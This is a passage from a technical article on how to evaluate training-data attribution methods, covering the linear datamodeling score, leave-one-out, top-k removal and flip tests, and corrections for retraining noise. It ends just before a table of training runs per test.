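This figure pools all the queries, so it is higher than it would be for a typical single query. Easy images have higher margins than hard ones whichever half of the data the network trains on, and a datamodel can reproduce that difference with w₀ alone. But Ilyas and colleagues also plotted three randomly chosen images separately and found a strong linear relation in each. The LDS avoids the effect of pooling by correlating predictions with results within each query before averaging.

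A linear function works surprisingly well, given that training takes hundreds of steps on a non-convex loss. Ilyas and colleagues admit they have very little justification for using one beyond the results.

### From fitted weights to any set of scores

Park and colleagues wanted a way to compare attribution methods that did not depend on a particular task, such as finding mislabelled data. Comparing scores with true leave-one-out effects, or with Shapley values (which average an example's contribution over all possible subsets), would take too much compute for large models.

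The check on held-out subsets offered an alternative. Datamodel weights are attribution scores, one per training example, and the check works just as well with scores from other sources. Because most attribution methods are additive, Park and colleagues could replace the fitted weights with scores from TracIn, influence functions or TRAK. They also used a rank correlation instead of Ilyas and colleagues' squared error. A fair comparison requires this change because gradient-based scores often have arbitrary units and no equivalent of w₀.

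Computing the LDS takes far fewer models than fitting a datamodel. Park and colleagues used up to 300,000 networks to fit datamodels on CIFAR-10, but only 500 to compute the LDS. A datamodel requires estimating 50,000 weights for each query, while the LDS requires only one correlation per query, averaged over queries.

Datamodels remain the natural benchmark because fitting them optimises nearly the same quantity that the LDS measures. Park and colleagues call them an "oracle" of sorts. Datamodels are therefore expected to have a high LDS. When a method that uses only a few trained networks also has a high LDS, that is evidence that its approximation works. TRAK reached an LDS comparable to datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the compute.

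TRAK's last step sets small scores to zero, and Park and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest LDS on a set of trained models. For CIFAR-10, they tuned it on the networks they had already trained to compute the scores, so they needed no extra models. This is a legitimate way to improve predictions, but comparisons with untuned methods partly reflect the tuning.

### How the LDS contains leave-one-out

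Suppose that the training set D has N examples and set α = 1 − 1/N. Every subset then lacks exactly one example. Let T be the sum of all N scores. For the subset without example i,

prediction = T − τᵢ

average measurement = F(D) − ELOO(i)

T and F(D) are the same for every subset, so they don't affect the order, and the two minus signs cancel. The LDS is therefore the Spearman correlation between the scores and the ELOO values of the removed examples. Bae and colleagues likewise describe ELOO as the ground truth for the LDS at α = 1 − 1/N. The LoRIF experiment on GPT-2 in the previous section was in effect an LDS with N = 1,024, M = 50 and R = 50.

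The two tests are thus points on one scale of subset size. Moving along it changes how large the differences between subsets are. If effects add up exactly and v is the variance of the ELOO values across training examples, the variance of F(S) between random subsets is approximately

N α(1 − α) v

This expression equals v when one image is removed from CIFAR-10 and 12,500v when half of the images are removed, so the standard deviation of the average margins is about 112 times as large in the second case. There is no reason for the retraining noise to grow nearly as much. The expression is largest at α = 0.5, so one half is a sensible default.

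Measurements by Bae and colleagues agree with this. They computed the LDS at several values of α and found that the order of the methods mostly stayed the same, but the LDS of every method fell sharply at α = 1 − 1/N. They attribute the fall to the difficulty of obtaining a reliable ground truth for a single removal, which the calculation above makes plausible. The calculation does not prove that the methods are equally accurate for single examples and for halves of the data, because a noisy ground truth would hide a real difference.

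### What the kept fraction changes

The kept fraction also changes what counts as the right score. For a given α, the effect of example i on an average subset is

E[F(S) given that S contains i] − E[F(S) given that S does not contain i]

At α = 1 − 1/N, this difference equals ELOO(i) minus the average ELOO of the other examples, so it ranks examples exactly as ELOO does. At α = 0.5, it is the average effect of adding the example to a random half of the data. Ilyas and colleagues prove that for half-size subsets, ordinary least-squares weights converge to this difference, up to a constant factor, as the number of subsets grows. A method could estimate ELOO perfectly and still have an LDS below 1 at α = 0.5, because an example can have a larger effect when half of the others are missing.

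Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky. When α is close to 1, nearly every subset still contains plenty of similar planes, so the margin hardly varies and no single image receives much weight. Smaller subsets sometimes lack a large part of this group, which reveals the group's combined effect and spreads the credit over its members. If the network classifies an unusual photograph correctly thanks to only a few training images, a larger α makes those images easier to find. With a small α, most of them are usually missing along with a great deal of other data, so their effect is hard to isolate.

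This reasoning is partly a hypothesis, and Ilyas and colleagues say that a theoretical account is still missing. In their simulated regression with overlapping groups of examples, datamodels fitted with a small α predicted better for large groups, and those fitted with a large α predicted better for small groups. The evidence on CIFAR-10 is more anecdotal. For one test image, the datamodel for α = 0.1 found a set of near-duplicates that the one for α = 0.5 missed, and for other images the reverse happened.

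Hong and colleagues describe the choice of subset size as a compromise, because very small subsets provide too little signal and training on very large ones takes almost as much compute as training on the full dataset.

The networks in an LDS test at α = 0.5 also train on less data than the deployed network someone may want to explain, 25,000 images each instead of 50,000. Bae and colleagues computed most methods' scores from networks trained on the full data, but for the version of TRAK that combines several models, they used networks trained on random halves. Park and colleagues designed TRAK this way to handle duplicated examples better. Its scores therefore come from the same kind of network as the test results, which may favour it at α = 0.5.

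### One set of retrained models for every method

The same 500 networks can be used to score every attribution method on every query, since evaluating them on another photograph takes only a forward pass through each. *Bergson* used one collection of 400 retrained GPT-2 models to score four methods on 50 queries, with average LDS ranging from 0.18 to 0.98.

Ilyas and colleagues reused trained networks across queries in the same way to fit datamodels for all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, including the training images. For a query that is itself a training image, they left out every subset that contained it. With α = 0.5, this halves the number of usable networks. They also released the predictions of about four million networks, each trained on either CIFAR-10 or the satellite photographs in Functional Map of the World (FMoW).

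A leave-one-out experiment can also be used to evaluate several methods, but each retrained network provides information about only one removed image. In an LDS experiment with 100 half-size subsets, each image is in about 50 subsets and absent from the rest. Five hundred runs therefore involve all 50,000 images, while a full ELOO experiment would need far more runs. But the LDS checks only sums of scores, so errors in individual scores can cancel out.

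The retrained models are also specific to a training recipe. Hong and colleagues tested five versions of influence functions, from the exact Hessian to increasingly rough approximations, and scored all five on the same retrained networks. But they also varied the network's depth, width and training time, and each new setting required about 5,000 more runs, so they restricted the study to small networks and 1,617 training images. Results may not carry over from one recipe to another. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, influence functions had a higher LDS than TracIn on networks trained close to convergence, but a lower one on networks trained for three epochs on partly corrupted data.

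### Removals that random groups do not resemble

People rarely want to know what happens if they delete a random half of their data. Suppose a photographer asks a company to delete her 40 harbour photographs from CIFAR-10, and the company wants to know whether the classifier will still recognise the ship. A random half of the training set would contain about 20 of her photographs, and the chance that it contained none is about one in a trillion. An LDS experiment therefore almost certainly would not include the case the company cares about. Choosing a larger α so that only 40 images are removed does not help, because 40 random images would come from all ten classes and have little in common.

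Her 40 photographs also make up less than 0.1% of the data. Unless they have unusually large effects, a method could misjudge all of them and its sums over 25,000 images would hardly change. Conversely, a method may gain some LDS from very coarse information. The number of ships in a random half typically differs from 2,500 by about 34. A method that gave every ship the same positive score and every other image zero could predict part of the resulting variation in the margin without distinguishing between ships.

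There is some evidence that datamodels fitted to random subsets also predict the effects of removing deliberately chosen groups. For each of many test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed 30 groups of 10 to 1,280 training images. They selected the groups by several rules, such as the highest TracIn scores, the closest representations, and the most positive or most negative datamodel weights. The Spearman correlation between the datamodels' predicted effects and the actual effects was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on FMoW.

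These are strong results for groups very different from random halves, though pooling images and group sizes again raises the correlations. They also come from datamodels fitted on at least 150,000 networks, so a method that needs less compute and has a moderate LDS might not do as well. Datamodels fitted at other values of α still predicted the effects well overall, but each was better for some kinds of removal and worse for others. For the photographer's request, the company would do better to retrain several times without her 40 photographs than to rely on a method's LDS.

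## Removing the highest-ranked examples

Top-k removal directly tests the effect of a small, deliberately chosen group of training images. Random halves of CIFAR-10 provide little information about such groups. An attribution method ranks the training images for the ship, and a researcher deletes the k highest-scoring images and retrains the network. If the method has found images that the network relied on, the ship's margin should fall.

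Papers run this test in several ways, and the names overlap. Some researchers delete a fixed number of examples and report the change in the measurement. Others repeat the deletion for growing k and plot a removal curve. The flip test measures how many deletions turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. "Brittleness test" can mean either the flip test or the change in the measurement after a fixed number of deletions. Bae and colleagues call the flip test subset removal counterfactual evaluation.

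### A fixed number of removals

1. Rank all training examples by their scores for the query.
2. Delete the top k, for instance 1% of the training set (500 images in CIFAR-10).
3. Retrain from scratch with several seeds and average the measurement.
4. Do the same after deleting k random examples.
5. Compare the two changes.

The random deletion serves as a control, because a network trained on less data may do worse whichever examples are missing. In a hypothetical case, the ship's margin falls from 3.0 to 1.2 without the top 500 images and to 2.9 without 500 random ones. Most of the first drop is then due to which images were removed.

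Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) introduced LoGRA in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*. Their brittleness test measures the change in the model's output after top-k removal, averaged over several seeds. They take a larger change to mean that the method is better at identifying the most valuable data. They also use the LDS to measure accuracy over the whole training set.

A language model has no single class label to flip, so the WikiText experiments measure perplexity after removal. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or part of a word). A loss of 3.00 gives a perplexity of about 20.1, and 3.05 gives about 21.1. Deleting the training passages that helped most with a query should raise the query's perplexity.

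A continuous measurement like this detects effects too small to change a label, and it works whether the model handles a query well or badly. But it has no natural threshold, so a rise of one point means little without a comparison. Removing random passages is a fairly weak comparison, because deleting almost any hundred articles about shipping would probably raise the perplexity of a passage about a harbour. Removing random articles on the same subject would be a stricter control.

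### Removal curves

Comparing methods at a single value of k can be misleading, because one method may be better at finding the ten most important images and another at finding the thousand most important. A removal curve shows the measurement at several values of k. The deleted groups are nested, so the top 20 images include the top 10.

Ilyas and colleagues produced such curves for CIFAR-10. For each of 300 test images, they deleted the k training images with the highest datamodel weights, doubling k from 10 to 1,280, and trained 20 networks after each deletion. They compared the average margin with that of 10,000 networks trained on the full data. In the five cases they plotted individually, the margin fell steadily as k grew. Averaging over 20 networks instead of using one considerably reduced the scatter between predicted and actual effects.

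The start of the curve is the most informative. A steep early drop means that the highest ranks contain images the network depends on. A drop that begins only after a thousand deletions could come from a good ranking or simply from the loss of data.

### The flip test

Bae and colleagues ran the flip test on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, the text task RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and RotatedMNIST, a set of digits turned by various angles. Their protocol has five steps:

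1. Train networks on the full training set with five seeds, and select 100 test examples that all five classify correctly.
2. For each of these queries, delete the k examples with the highest positive scores, starting with the smallest of six values of k.
3. Retrain with three seeds and check whether the networks misclassify the query on average.
4. If they do, count the query as flipped and stop. Otherwise go on to the next value of k.
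5. For each k, report the share of the 100 queries that flipped at that size or a smaller one.

Without early stopping, each method would need 100 × 6 × 3 = 1,800 training runs. Early stopping saves more runs for better methods, because their removals flip queries at smaller sizes. If half of the queries flip at the smallest size and the rest never do, the total is 1,050 runs.

Each method selects its own images, so evaluating five methods takes up to 9,000 runs, and a sixth would take up to 1,800 more. Bae and colleagues needed a total of 2,000 runs for the LDS on CIFAR-10.

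Early stopping assumes that a query that flips at one size would stay flipped at larger ones, which is plausible if the margin falls steadily. Early stopping also means that chance can only add to the count, because no later result can reverse a flip. Suppose a network gets a query right in 90% of runs, and deleting images has no effect on it. The query passes the five-seed selection 59% of the time. If "on average" means in at least two of the three networks, it then has a 2.8% chance of appearing to flip at each size, and about a 16% chance of doing so at one or more of the six. Running the same procedure with randomly chosen deletions would show how much of a method's curve comes from chance.

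Researchers can also find the flipping point more efficiently by bisection. According to Bae and colleagues, *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* (Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2023) uses this method. In a search between 0 and 1,280 images, a researcher would first delete 640. If the prediction flips, the next attempt deletes 320, and if not, it deletes 960. Five steps narrow the answer to a range of 40 images. However, a noisy result at an early step sends the rest of the search to the wrong range.

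The main flip experiments differ considerably in their settings:

| Experiment | Queries | Values of k | Networks per deletion | Deleted images may come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 300 | 10 to 1,280, doubling each time | 20 | Any class |
| Bae and colleagues | 100 | Six values | 3 | Any class |

These choices affect what a reported flip means. Ilyas and colleagues count a query as misclassified when its margin, averaged across networks, is below zero. This can happen even when most networks classify the query correctly. For example, margins of 0.5, 0.5 and −1.3 average −0.1, although two of the three networks are right.

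### How few removals flip a prediction

The flip test is based on what Ilyas and colleagues call data support, the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes networks misclassify the query on average. Finding it exactly would mean trying every possible set, which is infeasible because CIFAR-10 has about 10¹⁴⁰ different sets of 40 training images.

They used datamodels to guide the search instead. A datamodel is linear, so the k images whose removal lowers the predicted margin most are the k with the largest weights. For each test image, they retrained without the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, then interpolated between the average margins to estimate the k at which the margin reaches zero. The interpolation assumes that the margin never rises as k grows. The grid for 300 test images comes to 48,000 training runs.

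Deleting exactly the estimated number of images and retraining flipped the predictions for only 67% of the test images. The estimate marks the point where the average margin is zero, so a little noise decides the outcome. Deleting 20% more images than estimated flipped 92%, so the paper reports these larger image counts.

The estimated data support was less than 40 training images for about 20% of the test images, less than 100 for over a quarter, and at most 250 (0.5% of the training set) for about half. The introduction of *Datamodels* gives "less than 200" for the same half.

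The predictions therefore depend on surprisingly few images, but the percentages slightly exaggerate this. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and Ilyas and colleagues observe that the largest positive weights tend to belong to similar images of the query's class. If all 250 images were ships, they would be the 5% of training ships most useful for this photograph.

The number of deletions needed to flip a query also depends on how confident the networks were initially. A ship image with a margin of 0.3 may flip after a few deletions even if the ranking is mediocre, while one with a margin of 6 may still be classified correctly after its most important training images are removed. Ilyas and colleagues roughly estimate the number needed, with no retraining beyond that used to fit the datamodel, by adding up the largest weights until the sum exceeds the average margin. With a margin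 of 3.0 and weights of 0.05 each, this would take just over 60 images. The estimates correlated strongly with those from retraining.

Changing labels has a much stronger effect than deleting images. Ilyas and colleagues relabelled the training images with the highest weights, using the wrong class that networks already scored highest for the query. For half of the test images, 35 wrong labels were enough to change the prediction. Deleting a ship image only removes evidence for the right answer, while relabelling it "airplane" also adds evidence for the wrong one. Results from label-changing experiments therefore shouldn't be included in a comparison of removal tests.

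### Deleting one class

A method can do well on a top-k test by identifying little more than the query's class. If a researcher deletes 1,000 ships, the network trains on 4,000 ships and 5,000 images of every other class. With fewer and less varied ships in the training set, the network is less likely to predict "ship", so its prediction for a borderline photograph may flip regardless of which ships were deleted. A method that gave every ship a high score but ranked the ships randomly would therefore beat random deletion from the whole dataset, which would remove only about 100 ships among the 1,000 deleted images.

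One remedy is a fairer baseline that removes random images of the query's own class, as both Bae and colleagues and Ilyas and colleagues do. The gap between a method's curve and this baseline then shows how much the method's ranking adds beyond identifying the class.

The baseline results of Ilyas and colleagues also suggest that this confound is small when k is small. They compared datamodels with four alternatives, including random deletion within the class, and even the best of the four had to remove more than 600 images to flip 20% of the queries. Removing 40 of 5,000 ship images barely changes the class balance, so class alone cannot explain why removing 40 images chosen with datamodels also flipped 20%. The confound matters more in tests that delete a large part of a class.

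Even with this control, methods that select examples from several classes are at a disadvantage against those that select from only one. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, therefore let every method choose only among training examples of the query's class, a restriction they take from Singla and colleagues. At a given k, all methods then remove the same number of ships and differ only in which ones they remove. The restriction prevents methods from selecting images of other classes that support the prediction. This matters little if the most helpful images nearly always share the query's class, as the datamodel weights suggest.

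The tests that Tailor and colleagues ran had these settings:

| Dataset | Queries | Values of k, in equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 200 to 1,200 |
| Fashion-MNIST, a quarter of the training set | 100 | 50 to 300 |
| RTE | 50 | 20 to 120 |

On CIFAR-10, Tailor and colleagues delete between 4% and 24% of a single class. Restricting deletions to one class makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it also unbalances the classes as much as possible, which they warn may amplify the effect. The share of flipped predictions is therefore not a good measure of how fragile the classifier is. The grid of deletion sizes is also too coarse to distinguish a method that needs to remove 20 images to flip a prediction from one that needs to remove 190, because both flip it at the first step.

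Tailor and colleagues retrain from the same initial parameters with the same data order, to isolate the effect of the removal. The effect they measure is closer to the fixed-run effect discussed earlier than to an average over seeds. But with hundreds of images missing, the training batches cannot all stay the same, so a flip in one retrained network may be partly due to chance. They repeat the experiment with five seeds, which makes the overall share of flipped queries more reliable than the result for any single query.

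### Success and failure are not symmetrical

If networks trained without 40 particular images reliably misclassify the ship, then the smallest set of images whose removal changes the prediction contains at most 40. This is true even if the method used to choose the images was poor.

If the prediction does not flip, we can conclude much less. The attribution method may have missed the important images, or the k images it ranks highest individually may not be the best group of k to remove (see the section on redundant and interacting examples). There may still be a smaller set whose removal would flip the prediction.

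In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the best alternative to datamodels would have led a user to conclude that flipping a fifth of the predictions takes more than 600 deletions per prediction, when 40 were enough. The alternatives could have been stronger, since Ilyas and colleagues applied influence functions only to the network's last layer. But a user who tests only one method cannot tell how far its result is from the minimum. If removing the 100 highest-ranked images fails to flip a prediction, that is therefore poor evidence that no other set of 100 would flip it.

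A successful flip also doesn't show that each deleted image mattered. Thirty of 1,000 deleted ship images might account for the whole effect. Tailor and colleagues similarly point out that the test doesn't show whether the retrieved examples are the ones driving the prediction, so they added an experiment in which the cause was known. They stamped a small pattern, different for each class, on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images (50 per class) and gave these images a wrong label, so that the network learned to misclassify stamped images. For each stamped test image, they checked how many of the 50 responsible training images a method ranked in its top 50.

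TRAK came close to the best methods in their flip test on CIFAR-10, but it placed only 0.9% of the responsible images in its top 50. Ranking by embedding similarity did worse than TRAK in the flip test but found 98.5% of the responsible images. This task is probably unusually easy for a similarity method, because the 50 responsible images all carry the same visible pattern as the test image. Tailor and colleagues also ran TRAK on a single model instead of combining several, as is usual. Even so, the contrast is too large for success in a flip test to count as proof that a method finds the causes of a prediction.

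### The rest of the ranking

Suppose two methods agree on the 1,280 highest-ranked images and order the other 48,720 in opposite ways. A test that deletes at most 1,280 images from the top gives both methods the same result. This is harmless for someone who wants only the strongest supporting examples, but the test does not measure how well the methods rank weakly supporting images or images that weaken the prediction.

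A researcher can check the negative scores by deleting the lowest-ranked examples, which should raise the margin. Ilyas and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, deleting the 20 to 320 images with the most negative datamodel weights. These removals were among those whose predicted and actual effects agreed closely. A flip test doesn't work for these removals on correctly classified queries, because raising the margin of a correct prediction leaves it correct. The researcher has to measure the change in margin instead, or start from queries the network gets wrong and count how many deletions correct them.

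Checking the middle of the ranking is a useful addition to top-k removal, because a method can pass the top-k test with only some of the important images in its top ranks. Ilyas and colleagues deleted random groups of 20 to 2,560 images whose datamodel weights were exactly zero, and the effect on the margin was negligible, as predicted. This rules out the possibility that the method found some important images but gave others zero weight.

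Each extra check requires more retraining for every method and query. The results also depend on the training recipe. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated their deletions with ResNet-18, a larger network, datamodels fitted to ResNet-9 still predicted the effects, but less accurately. Removing a group of images that flips the prediction for the ship image with one architecture may therefore fail to flip it with another. Finding out how few images a deployed classifier depends on requires running the test with that classifier's architecture and training settings.

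## Retraining noise and the number of runs each test needs

A test needs more training runs when the effect of removing images is small compared with the variation between seeds. The relative size of the effect differs greatly between the three tests because they remove different numbers of images and choose them in different ways.

### Why groups give a larger signal

To derive the earlier formula for the variance between random subsets, suppose again that effects add exactly. Each training image i then contributes a fixed amount aᵢ to the average margin:

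F(S) = c + Σ aᵢ (over all i in S)

Let s² be the variance of these contributions across the N training images. For random subsets of k images, the variance of F(S) follows from three facts:

1. A given image is in the subset with probability p = k/N. A variable that is 1 when the image is in and 0 when it is out has variance p(1 − p).
2. For two different images, these variables have a covariance of −p(1 − p)/(N − 1). It is negative because the subset has a fixed size, so each image takes a place that another could have had.
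3. Subtracting the average contribution from every aᵢ shifts F(S) equally for all subsets of size k. We can therefore treat the contributions as summing to zero.

Adding up the variances and covariances gives

Var F(S) = s² · k(N − k)/(N − 1)

The variance is s² for single removals and about Ns²/4 for random halves, so the standard deviation is about √N/2 times as large for halves. On CIFAR-10, this is the factor of 112 given earlier. It is far smaller than the number of images removed, 25,000, because most of their contributions cancel out. For a training set of 1,024 examples, the factor is 16, so leave-one-out is at less of a disadvantage on small training sets, such as those in the concrete and GPT-2 experiments described earlier.

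### How noise shrinks a correlation

Vary and colleagues express retraining noise as a noise-to-signal ratio, λ, which is the variance between seeds on the same subset divided by the variance of F(S) between subsets. At α = 0.5, their median estimate of λ over queries is 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on QNLI and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. On CIFAR-10, changing the seed therefore typically moves the margin more than changing which half of the data the network trains on.

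One likely reason for the difference is that ResNet-9 starts from random weights in every run, while BERT and GPT-2 start from pretrained ones. The GPT-2 figure is not quite comparable with the others because its runs used the same seeds for every subset, and Vary and colleagues removed the part of each seed's effect that all subsets share before estimating the noise.

Noise in the retrained measurements reduces their correlation with the predictions:

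observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of seeds per subset. The noise averages to zero and is independent of the scores, so it leaves the covariance between predictions and measurements unchanged. But it adds λ/R times the signal variance to the variance of the averaged measurements, and the correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904.

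Using the median values of λ, the formula gives the share of the true correlation that remains:

| Model and dataset | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% | 92% |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 92% | 98% | Over 99% |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% | 99% |

Testing more subsets makes the estimate of the attenuated correlation more precise but does not remove the attenuation caused by retraining noise. On CIFAR-10, a method with a true correlation of 0.5 would score about 0.39 with the five seeds that Park and colleagues used and about 0.46 with the twenty that Bae and colleagues used.

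The formula is exact for Pearson correlation. Under the Gaussian approximation, a Pearson correlation r corresponds to a Spearman correlation of (6/π) · arcsin(r/2), so a Pearson correlation of 0.77 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.75. In the tests of Vary and colleagues, average LDS values differed from the Gaussian prediction by less than 0.006.

For any one query, attenuation shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor, so it does not change the methods' expected ranking. But λ varies between queries, and noisy queries have less weight in the average, so the average understates the performance of methods that do particularly well on those queries.

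### Single removals on CIFAR-10

A rough calculation, which Vary and colleagues did not make, uses the variance formula to extend their λ from random halves to single removals. It assumes that effects add, that an image has the same effect in a half-size training set as in the full one, that the noise is the same at both sizes, and that all seeds are independent.

Removing one image instead of half the data reduces the signal variance by a factor of about 12,500, so λ rises from 3.43 to about 43,000. After 100 seeds per removed image, even perfect scores would have a correlation of only

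1 / √(1 + 43,000/100) ≈ 0.05

To reach the 77% that random halves achieve with five seeds, a researcher would need 62,500 seeds for each removed image. For 100 removed images, that makes 6.25 million runs.

Telling perfect scores from useless ones on a single query takes roughly 170,000 runs when removing one image at a time, while about 18 would be enough with random halves. With M removed images, useless scores typically have a correlation of about 1/√M above or below zero. The 0.05 correlation of perfect scores is about twice that when M is roughly 1,700, and each image needs 100 seeds. Using fewer seeds and more images gives about the same total.

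The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. In the full training set, similar images can more easily make up for a missing one, which would make each image's effect smaller and λ larger. Sharing seeds between runs could reduce the noise. But even if λ were ten times smaller, perfect scores would have a correlation of only about 0.15 after 100 seeds.

Other settings are less extreme. On the same assumptions, λ for a single removal is about 2,400 on QNLI, with 50,000 training examples, and about 450 on WikiText-2, with 4,656. With 100 seeds, perfect scores would have correlations of 0.20 and 0.42, respectively. Leave-one-out is therefore most practical when fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small dataset.

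### Low leave-one-out correlations in published tests

Attenuation could explain why Bae and colleagues found that every method's LDS fell sharply at α = 1 − 1/N. It could cause such a fall even in a setting with little noise. Suppose λ is 0.1 (an invented value) for random halves of a training set of 6,144 MNIST digits. For single removals, λ would be about 154, and with ten seeds a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.10.

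The same problem affects a benchmark from Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) in *dattri*, a software library for data attribution. They left out each of 5,000 MNIST images in turn and trained a model on the rest, using both logistic regression and a three-layer neural network. Every method's scores correlated positively with the leave-one-out effects for logistic regression, but no method worked well for the neural network.

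Deng, Li and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that, in complicated models, influence functions are brittle and leave-one-out is less informative. But with one run per digit, noise alone could have kept the correlations low. If λ were 0.1 for random halves, it would be about 125 for single removals, and even perfect scores would have a correlation of only 0.09. The noise could have been lower if the runs shared a seed and stayed close together. Logistic regression largely avoids the problem because it has a single optimum.

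Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the LDS of most methods also dropped considerably between logistic regression and the neural network. The LDS test needed only 50 models trained on random halves of the training data, a hundredth of the number used for leave-one-out.

Wang and colleagues warn that a stable estimate of ELOO may require an extremely large number of runs, and evaluate their method with the LDS instead. That evaluation still took 41,000 runs, with 100 subsets in each of seven settings and 10 to 100 seeds per subset. They also cut CIFAR-10 down to 3,072 training images.

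### Correcting the LDS for retraining noise

Averaging over more seeds reduces attenuation but uses up runs that could go to more subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it:

1. Train at least two networks with different seeds on each subset.
2. For each subset, compute the variance of the measurement between seeds. Average these variances over all subsets to estimate the noise variance.
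3. Average the measurements for each subset and compute the variance of these averages between subsets. It contains both signal and noise.
4. Subtract the noise variance divided by R. The remainder estimates the variance of F(S).
5. Compute the correlation using this smaller variance.

Suppose each subset's result is the average of two runs, these averages have a variance of 0.05 across subsets, and the variance between seeds is 0.06. Seed noise then contributes 0.06/2 = 0.03 of the variance in the averages, and the signal contributes the remaining 0.02. Correcting for the noise raises a measured correlation of 0.30 to 0.30 × √(0.05/0.02) ≈ 0.47.

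The correction's advantage over plain averaging grows with the number of runs. Vary and colleagues prove that, with B runs in total, the error of plain averaging shrinks at least as fast as B^(−1/3) if the number of seeds is well chosen. With the correction and a fixed number of seeds, the error shrinks at least as fast as B^(−1/2). If the errors follow these rates, reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many runs with plain averaging and 100 times as many with the correction.

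To test the correction, they trained large collections of models on random halves:

| Model and dataset | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Total runs | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 300 | 40 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| BERT, QNLI | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 481 |

They set aside some seeds to compute a reference value for the LDS, then estimated it from smaller samples of the remaining runs. As the number of runs grew, the error of plain averaging levelled off near the value predicted by the attenuation formula, while the corrected estimates continued to improve. On CIFAR-10, averaging over even 20 seeds left a bias, which the correction substantially reduced using only two seeds. The correction also improved the GPT-2 results, although the proofs assume independent subsets and sharing seeds can make the subsets' results dependent.

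Published LDS values usually include attenuation, so comparing a new method with them requires the value that five seeds would have given. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise-free correlation and λ from two seeds per subset, then apply the attenuation formula with R = 5. This was as accurate as actually using five seeds and took 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer runs. Going from five seeds to two would reduce the number of runs by a factor of 2.5 if the number of subsets stayed the same.

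The correction cannot make leave-one-out usable on CIFAR-10. After 100 seeds, the signal would make up only about 0.2% of the variance between averages, while a variance estimated from 100 removed images is typically off by about 14%, so subtracting the noise would leave mostly estimation error. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues never let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance, so the correction can at most double a correlation.

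### Using fewer subsets

A Spearman correlation computed from a small number of subsets is also biased, usually towards zero. With M subsets, the expected error is

3(τ − ρ) / (M + 1)

where ρ is the true Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. For tau, we compare all pairs of subsets and take the share that the predictions put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order. If ρ is 0.5 and the data are Gaussian, τ is about 0.35. The bias is then −0.005 with 100 subsets and −0.04 with ten.

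At the usual 100 subsets this hardly matters. With far fewer, it can be the main source of error, because averaging over queries reduces random errors but not a bias they all share. Vary and colleagues remove it with a formula from 1948 that combines the two measured coefficients:

corrected ρ = ((M + 1) × measured ρ − 3 × measured τ) / (M − 2)

The correction needs no extra training runs. On CIFAR-10, corrected estimates from 32 subsets were as accurate as uncorrected ones from 96, and only four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2% of the LDS. These figures are for TRAK scores combined from 100 models, with 40 retrained networks per subset and results averaged over 2,000 queries. Much of the random error evidently cancelled across queries, even though all queries shared the same subsets. The reported errors are relative to the LDS on all 300 subsets in the collection, so they do not include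 the uncertainty from drawing those 300.

Attribution scores are also noisy because they depend on the particular model used to compute them. Averaging scores from several models reduces this noise and raises the LDS. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the LDS of larger groups of models to within 0.008 using only two models. On CIFAR-10, where single-model TRAK scores were noisier, they needed five. These predictions show how much a method would improve with more models, whereas correcting for retraining noise removes an error in the test.

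### Top-k removal on the same scale

The assumptions used for single removals also allow a rough estimate of how many runs top-k removal needs. Suppose the 50,000 effects on the ship's margin follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The 100 largest effects then average about 3.17s, so removing those images lowers the margin by about 317s.

For comparison, the average margin varies by about 112s between random halves, and single runs vary by √3.43 × 112s ≈ 207s between seeds. Removing 100 random images would typically change the margin by only 10s. Removing the best 100 images therefore changes the margin much more than removing a random group of the same size, and by more than it typically varies between random halves.

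| Images removed | Total effect | Runs for an effect twice the noise |
|---|---|---|
| The most helpful image | 4.2s | About 9,700 |
| The best 10 | 38s | About 120 |
| The best 100 | 317s | 2 |
| The best 500 | 1,330s | 1 |

The last column is for one query and assumes that the ranking is perfect and that the researcher already knows the average margin on the full data precisely. If the scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects and both are normally distributed, removing the 100 highest-ranked images lowers the margin by only about 127s, and the number of runs needed rises from two to about 11.

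Real effects may be less evenly distributed. If a few images have very large effects, the change from removing the top ten could be easier to detect than the table suggests.

### Sampling error in flip rates

The flip test has a further source of error, because the queries are only a sample. If half of 100 queries flip, the standard error of the flip rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or five percentage points. A 95% interval is therefore about 40% to 60%. At a flip rate of 20%, the standard error is four points.

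Comparing two methods on the same queries is somewhat more precise, because only the queries on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose 18 of 100 queries flip only with method A and 12 flip only with method B. Method A's flip rate is six points higher, but the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

In the flip test of Bae and colleagues, each query needs up to 18 runs per method. Narrowing the 95% interval to plus or minus two points around a flip rate of 50% would take about 2,400 queries, or up to 43,200 runs per method. By contrast, adding queries to an LDS experiment requires no retraining.

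### Runs per test

The total also depends on whether methods can share retrained models. The table below combines published experiments with a few calculated examples.

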